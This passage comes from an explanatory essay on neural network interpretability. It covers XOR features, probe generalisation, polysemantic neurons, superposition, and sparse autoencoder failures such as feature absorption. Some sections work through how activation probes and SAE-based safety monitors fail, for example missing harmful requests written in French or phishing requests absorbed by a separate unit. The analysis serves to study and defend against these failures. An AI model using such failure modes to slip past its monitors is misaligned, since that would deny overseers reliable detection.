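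*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) shows how a by-product like this can arise. Its toy network had 100 inputs, of which three were on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. It was trained to make the "and" of every pair of inputs readable. With 4,950 pairs, the network could not give each pair its own neuron. Instead, each neuron gave every input one of two weights, around 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random. For any two inputs, this creates four classes of neuron, depending on which weight each input gets. The classes respond differently enough that a weighted sum of them reproduces "and", with some noise from the other inputs. Other weighted sums reproduce XOR or any other truth table, although the network was trained only for "and".

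Newgas got a similar pattern with the first layer frozen at random values, which seems to conflict with Marks's result on shuffled LLaMA. Noise may explain the difference. In a quick test by Fabien Roger, random ReLU layers made XOR readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Random weights can apparently make XOR readable under favourable conditions, which shuffled LLaMA may not have met.

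A network could not store every possible XOR, and neither explanation requires it to. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, but more than 10³⁰ combinations of all sizes. Shah therefore expected the effect to fade quickly as combinations include more features.

### A feature that never varies in training

Suppose a developer trains a probe for harmful requests using only English text. Let a be "harmful" and b be "written in French". On English text, "a" and "a XOR b" apply to the same requests, but on French text they are opposites. Goodman's puzzle has the same structure. If a is "green" and b is "not observed before the cut-off", then "a XOR b" is "grue" among green and blue objects. In both cases the training examples fit "a" and "a XOR b" equally well, but a probe can still learn one rather than the other if its direction is stronger in the activations.

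A short calculation shows by how much. Write yes as +1 and no as −1, and suppose the network stores a at strength 1 and "a XOR b" at strength s, along perpendicular directions. In the English training data, every harmful request lies at (1, s) and every harmless one at (−1, −s). The boundary with the widest gap has weights in the proportion (1, s). A harmful request in English then scores

1 × 1 + s × s = 1 + s²

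In French, the second number changes sign, and the score becomes

1 × 1 + s × (−s) = 1 − s²

Harmless requests have the same scores with a minus sign. If s = 1, all French requests score zero and the probe can only guess. If s = 0.5, a harmful request's score falls from 1.25 to 0.75 in French, but it is still positive, so the probe classifies the request correctly. A fainter XOR direction therefore lowers the probe's confidence but doesn't necessarily cause errors. Shah made this point in reply to Marks, who had argued that readable XORs should ruin a probe's performance on unfamiliar data.

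A loss of confidence still matters for a monitor. If each activation has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, the error rate at s = 0.5 rises from about 1.3% on English to 9% on French. With a threshold of 1 instead of 0, the probe would miss about two-thirds of harmful French requests. The loss also grows with the number of features that never vary in training. If there are k such features, and the network stores the XOR of a with each of them at strength s, the score falls from 1 + ks² to 1 − ks² when all of them change. At s = 0.5, four such features bring it to zero.

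Marks's probes show both outcomes. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements did much worse on negated ones. The calculation suggests that "truth XOR speaker" is faint and "truth XOR not" is strong. That would make sense, because "truth XOR not" is whether the city and country match, which the model has to compute anyway.

The obvious remedy is to vary b in training. If half the requests are in French, "a XOR b" is right only half the time, so giving it weight doesn't help the probe. Similarly, *The Geometry of Truth* reports that adding negated statements about cities to the training data made probes better at classifying negated statements about Spanish translations. But developers can only vary the features they think of. Shah regarded the problem as an ordinary accidental correlation in the training data, while Marks thought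 it was new in one respect, because there are far too many possible XORs to balance by hand. It is unclear how much this problem contributes to actual failures. Truth probes often fail on unfamiliar tasks, as *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports, but there could be many other reasons for that.

Newgas points out that in the toy network, the weights needed to read XOR are twice as large in total as those needed to read a single input. This helps because most training methods penalise large weights and so tend to favour the plain feature, although the preference can reverse in some settings.

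A test can also show whether a probe for a readable feature works under conditions it wasn't trained on. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) takes eight conditions, the number that three yes-or-no features produce, and considers all 35 ways to split them into two groups of four. For each split, an ordinary test trains and tests a linear classifier on examples from all eight conditions. A stricter test trains it on three conditions from each group and tests it on the remaining two. In the two-feature example with s = 0.5 and no noise, probes for a and "a XOR b" both get every answer right on an ordinary test. A strict test trains each probe with one value of the other feature and tests it with the opposite value. The probe for a still gets every answer right, but a probe for "a XOR b" trained only on harmless requests mostly learns b and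 gets every answer wrong on harmful requests.

### One boundary or several

A monitor can also require several detectors to fire together. Zhang and colleagues work out what this adds for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They treat a concept as a set of points in activation space, where C is the set of members and D is the set of non-members. The convex hull of C, written Conv(C), is the smallest convex region that contains all the members and everything between them.

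A single ReLU unit can be active on all of C and none of D exactly when the two convex hulls don't meet:

Conv(C) ∩ cl(Conv(D)) = ∅

Here ∩ means overlap, ∅ means that there is none, and cl adds the boundary points of a region, which makes no difference for a finite set of examples. If the concept requires several units to be active together, the condition is weaker:

Conv(C) ∩ cl(D) = ∅

Non-members may now surround the concept, because different units can exclude different non-members, but they can't lie between members. A unit active at two points is also active at every point between them, so a group of units that covers C must cover its whole convex hull.

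XOR on the flat square fails the first condition but passes the second. Its members are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its non-members are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both hulls contain the centre of the square, so one unit isn't enough. But neither non-member lies on the line between the members, and two units can pick out XOR without a stored "and". One computes a + b − 0.5 and the other computes 1.5 − a − b, and both are positive only when exactly one feature is present.

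A concept with members at −1 and +1 and a non-member at 0 fails both conditions. Any unit's score at 0 is the average of its scores at −1 and +1, so if both of those are positive, the score at 0 is too. Adding more units doesn't change that. "Fraud or weapons" would be such a concept if fraud lay at −1, weapons at +1, and ordinary requests at 0. A monitor could still detect it with two units by raising an alarm when either is active.

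The conditions apply only to units that act independently. In a Top-K SAE, only the K units with the highest scores stay active on each input. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three units and K = 2. The first unit always scores 1, and the others score x + 2 and −x + 2. At x = 0 the others both score 2, so the first is inactive. At x = −2 and x = 2, one of the others scores 0, so the first is active. A single Top-K unit can therefore be active on both sides of a gap. Even for independent units, the conditions establish only that suitable units could exist, not that training will find them.

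### A lattice of regions

Zhang and colleagues use two operations to describe what the units of a trained SAE can express. Given a set of inputs A, f(A) is the set of units active on every input in A. Given a set of units M, g(M) is the set of inputs on which all of those units are active. Applying both to a concept C gives g(f(C)), the smallest set of inputs containing C that the SAE can describe by requiring certain units to all be active. If g(f(C)) equals C, the SAE can express the concept exactly.

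Suppose one unit is active on all harmful requests, a second only on fraud, and a third only on weapons. Fraud and weapons share only the first unit, so the smallest region that contains both also contains other harmful requests, such as those about self-harm. Without the first unit, fraud and weapons share no unit, and the smallest region that contains both is the set of all inputs, including harmless ones. These two cases correspond to the "shared" and "list" networks described earlier.

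The regions that an SAE can describe, ordered by inclusion, form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a largest describable region inside both and a smallest describable region around both. The region inside both is always their exact overlap, because a description can require the units of both, so the SAE can describe "A and B" exactly. The region around both may be much larger than the two combined, as the example shows, so a description that covers "A or B" may also cover other things.

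### Intersections of trained units

In experiments, requiring several units together helped most where the geometry suggests it should. Zhang and colleagues measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged inputs that belong to the concept with the share of the concept's members that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect match. In two-dimensional synthetic data, the best single ReLU unit reached an F1 of 0.405 on a concept surrounded by others, while seven units together reached 0.887. Of 15 other concepts (ten classes of photographs and five levels of review rating), 13 had their best ReLU score with several units. But for 12 of the 15, the best overall score came from a single Top-K unit, which can cover regions that no single ReLU unit can.

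The team also trained SAEs on photographs that included no tench, a kind of fish, and then looked for combinations of units that detected tench anyway. The best Top-K combination scored 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single unit when the training data included tench. The best ReLU combination scored 0.74. Of the pictures it flagged, 94% were tench, but it found only 61% of the tench. These results are encouraging, but a monitor faces a harder test, because the researchers used labelled pictures of tench to choose the units, and tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate.

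For language, they studied 36 SAEs trained on Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens made up of letters. A linear probe identified a token's first letter with an accuracy of 0.958. But when the researchers took the smallest unit that was active on most tokens beginning with a given letter, it matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b" in one SAE was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". A typical unit of this kind seemed to detect something like "the letter near the start". So the SAEs' units don't pick out the first letter as a category, even though it can be read from Gemma's activations.

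The researchers then examined 120 pairs of units that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. They asked the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 to write a short rule for the tokens on which both units were active, then to pick out such tokens from new ones using only that rule. The rules reached an F1 above 0.7 for 37 of the pairs, or 31%. Rules for tokens on which only one unit of the pair was active reached that score for 1% to 4% of pairs.

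A language model judged that 14 of the 37 overlaps were the obvious shared meaning of the two units. For example, one unit responded to names from the ancient world and another to words for "outdated", and together they picked out words such as "ancient" and "fossil". Another 16 captured only part of what the units shared. The remaining seven were new, meaning that the model found nothing in common between the units. One such pair combined forms of "add" with verbs of arranging and sorting, and its overlap consisted of verbs such as "insert" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94. These seven look most like conjunctions that form their own categories, but the evidence is thin. The model's judgements about whether an overlap captured the shared meaning did not predict which rules worked on new tokens. Being active together did not guarantee a meaning either, since six of the 120 overlaps had no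 pattern that the model could describe, even with units that were active together 18 times as often as chance.

Detectors did worse on conjunctions chosen by people. The table shows how often a detector reached an F1 above 0.7, counting each SAE separately. "Two units" means the overlap of the units that best covered each part, and "several units" means the best overlap of a larger group.

| Conjunction | Cases | One unit | Two units | Several units |
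|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter and second letter | 11,484 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| First letter and a leading space or capital | 1,872 | 0.0% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Leading space and capital | 36 | 0% | 36% | 33% |
| Word list (such as weekdays) and a leading space or capital | 972 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Almost no single unit represented a conjunction, and pairs of units did so regularly only for a leading space combined with a capital letter. The main obstacle seems to have been that units detected the individual features poorly, which requiring two of them to fire together can't fix. For combinations of a letter with a leading space or a capital, how well the pair detected the combination closely tracked how well the weaker unit detected its own feature, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

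## Units that respond to several things

Researchers also find composite concepts by examining an existing unit in a network and discovering that a strange mix of inputs activates it. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) calls many neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection, and concludes that neurons are not a natural unit for understanding a network.

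"Cat face or car front" is a disjunctive concept. Whether the neuron represents one category depends on why it responds to both, and there are at least three possible reasons.

### Pooling, lack of space and unnamed properties

A neuron may pool different views of one object. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues report that InceptionV1 has some neurons for left-facing dog heads and others for right-facing ones. A later neuron takes input from both and responds to a dog head facing either way. "Left-facing or right-facing dog head" is a clumsy name for a single category, much like Kim's "African or non-African emerald".

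A neuron may also respond to unrelated things because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose a network has four neurons and stores each concept on a pair of them. There are six pairs, so the network can store six concepts, and each neuron responds to three of them. A later neuron can still recognise the concept on neurons 1 and 2 by requiring both to be active. This fails when two concepts appear together. If one is on neurons 1 and 3 and the other is on 2 and 4, all four neurons are active, and all six concepts appear to be present. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, such as cat faces and car fronts. The concepts that share a neuron in this way do not form a category.

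The things a unit responds to may share a real property that the researcher doesn't recognise. Suppose a neuron in a language model responds to descriptions of ice melting, ink spreading through a glass of water, and gas escaping from a cylinder. Someone who has never studied thermodynamics would call it polysemantic, but a physicist would notice that entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer can see, rises in all three. The physicist would also predict that the neuron responds to salt dissolving in soup but not to water freezing in a tray, since the water's entropy falls as it freezes.

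The list of inputs looks much the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as how a unit responds to new inputs. *Zoom In* treated the cat-and-car neuron as polysemantic, but Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If that is right, a bare V should activate the neuron, and a cat seen from behind should not.

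The connections around a neuron can also help show whether it pools related things or represents unrelated concepts in superposition. A pooling neuron takes input from separate detectors, and later layers can treat all its activations alike. Under superposition, later layers have to tell the concepts apart, so some later neuron should combine this neuron's output with that of others. Retraining the network at a different size also helps. If the neuron mixes concepts because the network lacks space, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. A smaller network may also pool more, but the things it pools should be related.

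### The dispute over how common mixtures are

Superposition was the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons for several years. Early attempts to interpret neurons in language models went badly. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an OpenAI project the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure used.

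Both figures come from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay in which Cammarata argues against this view. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started the OpenAI project and helped make the case for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

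Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds, but the smaller ones didn't start mixing cars with unrelated things. This is fairly strong evidence against lack of space as the main explanation, at least in this network. The essay also retracts *Zoom In*'s example of superposition, a circuit in which a network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons. Later neurons would have to recover the car feature from that combination, and Cammarata says none do.

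The main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main function, though many also have minor, closely related ones. Roughly 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are still unexplained.

Separating a neuron's positive and negative poles makes sense because they have opposite effects on the model. A neuron multiplies a fixed direction by its own activation and adds the result to the model's activations. If the direction is (2, 0, −1), an activation of 3 adds (6, 0, −3), and an activation of −3 adds (−6, 0, 3). The two signs can therefore serve different functions. But separating them also makes neurons look more specialized, because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one for each sign, counts as two poles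 with one function each.

The 90% also depends on which activations researchers ignore as too weak. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. Whether these responses amount to one function is a matter of judgement. Some of its other responses looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word was often "boat", which the auditing tool had missed because it used only earlier text. When Cammarata considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on any of these numbers.

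Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemantic neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually starts responding to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, so the result isn't an arbitrary mixture. But the first and last cases have almost nothing in common, and someone who had studied the neuron's response to "iy" would have no reason to expect a response to "do it yourself". A neuron's responses can therefore develop through reasonable steps without picking out a projectible category.

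### Goodfire's second study and its critics

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, describes the method more fully. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these pathways into "modes". Two inputs on different topics can belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way. By this standard, most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are polysemantic.

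To test how much weak activations matter, the team kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts on each token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by just 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders.

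*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), extended the 2.9% test to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a single clear job, explaining one prediction may involve a great many jobs. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

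The group also questions how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. A neuron in an expert subnetwork receives only the tokens that the router sends there, and may look specialised for that reason alone. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. The group has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It plans to test the 90% figure but has not published a result.

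Other researchers have objected more broadly. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture.

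### What a neuron adds

Most earlier studies judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

One of their examples is a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It contributes the word "John" both when the model is asked about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one clear meaning.

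This neuron illustrates a category that is real for the model but not in the world. Hacking tools and evangelists share little except the name, but the model needs that name to predict the next word. A monitor that used the neuron to detect password cracking would also flag text about Bible study. For safety applications, Shone and Dunlap therefore chose neurons by both what activates them and what they add. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

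Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a share of sampled cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, so the two figures measure different things. A neuron that always adds one concept can still respond to many unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap's result also depends on the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates directions inside a model into words. The lens estimates how a small change at one layer affects what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add a lot of noise to this average, and offer an improved version that mostly leaves them out. Shone and Dunlap did not rely only on the lens, since they also tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

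Even if critics of superposition are right about neurons, probes may still have to deal with it, because they usually read the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models probably pack extra features into this stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not into their neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and correcting the errors is probably not worthwhile.

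### Concepts without a word

The entropy example raises the possibility that a network has concepts that people lack. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is likely, and that people should invent new words both for such concepts and for human concepts that machines lack. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. People already have words for length and variety, so these trials are stronger evidence that the method works than that unnamed concepts exist.

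Explaining a polysemantic neuron by a property its inputs share is risky. Any two things share indefinitely many properties, as Fodor observed, so a determined researcher can always find something that cat faces and car fronts have in common. An explanation is worth very little unless it also predicts how the neuron will respond to inputs that aren't already on the list.

Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions of neurons in this way. A second language model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This test is easy because random text is seldom close to a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the second model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid 73% of the restorable damage from switching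 the neuron off. The descriptions also helped to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results make it hard to dismiss the descriptions as stories invented after the fact, but a description that predicts activations very well can still be a list, such as "fires on the Titanic and on tax law".

### Teaching one word for two things

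Another way to study disjunctive concepts is to teach them and see which ones a learner can pick up. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, did this with small photographs from ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. An image network called DINOv2, which Vera kept fixed, turned each photograph into a list of numbers. Vera then trained simple learners on a few examples of each concept, labelled with nonsense words from Lewis Carroll such as "slithy" and "mimsy", and tested whether they could name new photographs.

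Some words stood for a single category and others for a pair of categories. Vera sorted the pairs by how far apart the network placed the two categories.

| What the word covers | How well learners named new photographs |
|---|---|
| One category | Best |
| Two categories close together | Still well |
| Two categories at a middling distance | Worse |
| Two categories far apart | Close to chance |

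Distance should matter to learners that work by measuring it, so a further experiment is more informative. From a set of 100 categories, Vera chose pairs for which similarity of appearance and similarity of meaning disagree. For example, dolphins and sharks look alike, while dolphins and beavers look quite different but are both mammals. Distance in the image network explained about 24% of the variation in accuracy that meaning left unexplained. Relatedness in meaning explained only 0.2% beyond distance, no more than expected by chance. So a good reason to group two things, such as biological kinship, doesn't help a learner if the network has placed them far apart.

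The poor results for distant pairs may be partly due to the learner. Vera's main learner averages the examples of each word and gives a new photograph the word with the most similar average. Suppose four categories lie at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "slithy" covers the first two and "mimsy" the others. Both averages are (0, 0), so the learner can only guess. The four points form the XOR square rotated by 45 degrees, so a linear probe also fails, but a learner that remembers each example gets every answer right. In Vera's experiments, learners that kept individual examples did consistently better than learners that averaged them at the reverse task, picking a photograph for a given word. Their advantage was largest on concepts whose members are related but form several clusters.

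### Measuring how convex concepts are

Gärdenfors's proposal that natural concepts form convex regions can also be tested by measurement. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) introduces two measures of convexity and applies them to networks for images, sound, human movement, text and medical images. Both measures start with pairs of inputs that the network puts in the same class.

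The Euclidean measure draws a straight line between the activations of the two inputs at some layer. It takes ten evenly spaced points on the line, runs the rest of the network from each, and counts how many the network still assigns to the class. If nine are, the pair scores 0.9. The graph measure uses only real inputs. It connects each input's activation to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest route between the pair through these connections. The score is the share of stops on the way that belong to the class. If three of five stops do, the pair scores 0.6. A pair with a direct connection scores 1, and a pair with no route scores 0.

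The two measures can disagree about concepts that look like lists. Suppose a classifier flags fraud and weapons requests, which form two distant clusters with no real inputs on the straight line between them. The classifier may still flag every point on that line, which gives a Euclidean score of 1. But a path through real inputs may have to pass through harmless requests, which lowers the graph score. A class made of separate pieces can therefore have a high Euclidean score. At the last layer, a high Euclidean score is guaranteed, because a network that picks the class with the highest linear score always produces convex regions there.

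Tětková and colleagues found approximate convexity in all five kinds of data. After fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), networks tended to be better at recognising the classes that had been more convex beforehand. That fits the idea that convexity helps learning, but some classes may just be easier and so score higher on both convexity and recognition. Most of the classes were ordinary ones, such as types of object in photographs, so the result provides little evidence about categories as varied as "harmful".

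Fine-tuning generally made the classes more convex. Vera's learners used a fixed network and failed on distant pairs. A network that can change during training may be able to bring the members of a list closer together, making the list more like a single category for the model, regardless of what its members have in common outside the model.

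## Units that respond only to a combination

A unit can also mislead researchers by being too specific. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to replace polysemantic neurons with units that each have one meaning. Many SAE units do respond to one recognisable thing, but that thing can be a conjunctive concept, such as "blue square". If the network stores colour and shape separately, a blue-square unit may not correspond to anything the network uses.

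### The cost of a blue square

Suppose a network processes pictures of single shapes, each of which is a red, green or blue circle, square or triangle. An SAE could have six units, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active on every picture. It could instead have nine units, one for each combination, with only one active on every picture. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to explain why large SAEs tend to contain compounds.

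| Dictionary | Units needed | Units active on a blue square | Their total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

The last column assumes that "blue" and "square" each have strength 1, along perpendicular directions, so each of the two part units outputs 1. The compound unit's direction points halfway between them, and its output is the distance from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which is √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the picture perfectly, so a penalty on the number of active units (one versus two) or on their total output (1.41 versus 2) favours the combinations. (SAE training usually fixes the length of every unit's direction, because otherwise a longer direction with a smaller output would give the same reconstruction and a lower output penalty.)

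A limited number of units makes an SAE less likely to learn compounds. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the parts need 200 units and the combinations need 10,000. An SAE with 1,000 units would keep the fewest units active on average by giving the most common pairs their own units.

Anders, Neo and colleagues looked for this effect in a tiny network (*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, 2024). Each input combined one of two x features with one of two y features. The network compressed all four features into two numbers, with the x features at opposite ends of one axis and the y features at opposite ends of the other. Sparse autoencoders trained on these numbers mostly learned diagonal directions, each of which stood for a pair of features. This happened whether the two features in an input always had equal strength or varied in strength independently.

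In the discussion below the post, a reader pointed out that with equal strengths, every data point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are at least as plausible as the axes as the true features. Anders agreed. Independent strengths make a better test, because the points fill a square. But even then, diagonal units produce slightly less total output. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total averages about 0.94 with diagonal units and 1 with units along the axes.

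The team also tried data in which three-quarters of the inputs contained only one feature. Reconstructing a single feature takes two diagonal units, so on this data units for the original features incur a lower average penalty than diagonal units (0.63 against 0.77). The SAEs found the original features more often, but still not reliably. The penalty therefore can't fully explain these failures, and training probably got stuck on a poor solution.

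### Feature absorption

A blue-square unit is at least easy to recognise for what it is. A subtler problem arises when one concept is a special case of another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call it feature absorption, and their main example is the word "short", which starts with S. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An SAE might have one unit for words that start with S and another for "short". Both would be active on "short".
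2. If the "short" unit's direction also includes the direction for S, that unit can reconstruct the whole activation for "short" by itself.
3. The S unit is then redundant on "short", and any output from it adds to the penalty. Training therefore favours weights that keep it at zero there.
4. The S unit still responds to "snake" and "salt", so it looks like a detector for S. But it now detects words that start with S and aren't "short".

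Absorption reduces the number of active units from two to one, as with the blue square, but it also changes what the general unit means. Someone who checks the unit by looking at the inputs that activate it will see only words that start with S, and will miss the exceptions because those don't activate it.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the unit for the first did not activate if the second was present, and the unit for the second combined the directions of both features. The other two units were unaffected. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setup.

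They then found the "short" case itself in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Unit 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where unit 1085 is active instead. Unit 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the S direction as unit 6510's is. But unit 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as unit 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction. Switching off unit 1085 affected the model's tendency to spell "short" with an S far more than switching off any other unit. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the S component from the unit's direction.

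The team found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. No SAE had units that detected first letters as well as linear probes did, partly because of absorption.

A monitor might raise an alarm when an SAE's general "harmful request" unit is active. Phishing requests may be common enough in the SAE's training data to have their own unit. If that unit absorbs the general one, the monitor misses phishing altogether. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the general unit's output on phishing is exactly zero. An ordinary test may not reveal the problem. If 40 of 1,000 harmful test requests are phishing and the monitor catches all the rest, its detection rate is still 96%. The problem probably affects common kinds of harm most, because they are the most likely to have their own units.

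The activation still contains the information, so a linear probe that reads the whole activation can find the general direction inside the phishing unit's contribution. Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, so this example is an extrapolation, but they give a similar warning about using SAE units to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units splits into smaller ones. Most of their experiments used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 units.

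To compare two SAEs, they moved units from the larger one into the smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a unit improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it adds information that SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the SAE now represents the same thing twice, and the unit should replace its counterparts instead of being added to them. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they used a shortcut based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. For GPT-2, they treated a unit as new if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

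In the SAE with 1,536 units, 657 units had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding new units and swapping the others turned the smallest SAE, in stages, into one with 12,288 units, and both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average.

Some units in the larger SAEs resembled several units in a smaller one. A blue-square unit, for example, would have a similarity of about 0.71 to both "blue" and "square". To see whether such units were compounds, the team trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's 49,152 units. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from about four entries in a dictionary of 2,304.

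| Unit in the large SAE | Units the meta-SAE used to rebuild it |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, actions, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android operating system | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Given the descriptions of a unit's parts and five candidate units, a language model chose the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the units of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which supports the idea that large SAEs combine things that small SAEs represent separately.

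It is less clear that the parts make up the whole. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. "Famous German scientist" also fits Max Planck, so a unit that responds to Einstein in particular must contain something more, which may be some of the unexplained 45%. The parts may themselves be compounds, because the meta-SAE's training also limits how many units are active.

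Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, because small SAEs leave out features and large ones add compounds. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

### Adding an adjective

If SAE units were basic parts, their combinations should be predictable. "Yellow shovel" should activate the units for "shovel" plus others for "yellow", because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns and up to five adjectives for each. They recorded which units were active on the noun in sentences like "This is a shovel", then checked how many stayed active when they added adjectives.

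Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's units switched off, and the share grew with more adjectives. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In artificial data with known features, however, a combination activated roughly the units of both its parts, as expected, when the SAE was wide enough.

Absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" unit would take over from "shovel", may not explain such losses, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost units at similar rates. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that overlap between the units' directions can account for losses this large. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these now scored close to zero on the noun itself rather than strongly negative, so the adjective had apparently not suppressed them.

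Some of the change may come from the model rather than the SAE. The activation on "shovel" also has to help predict the next words, which may depend on the earlier text. Either way, a harmless change of wording can switch off some of the units for a concept, which is a problem for a monitor that relies on a fixed set of units for each concept.

### Composites by design and atoms by definition

One response to unwanted compounds is to build composites deliberately. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use units whose outputs are based on squares. The simplest kind, an atomic unit, measures how far the activation x extends along a direction w and squares the result:

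(w·x)²

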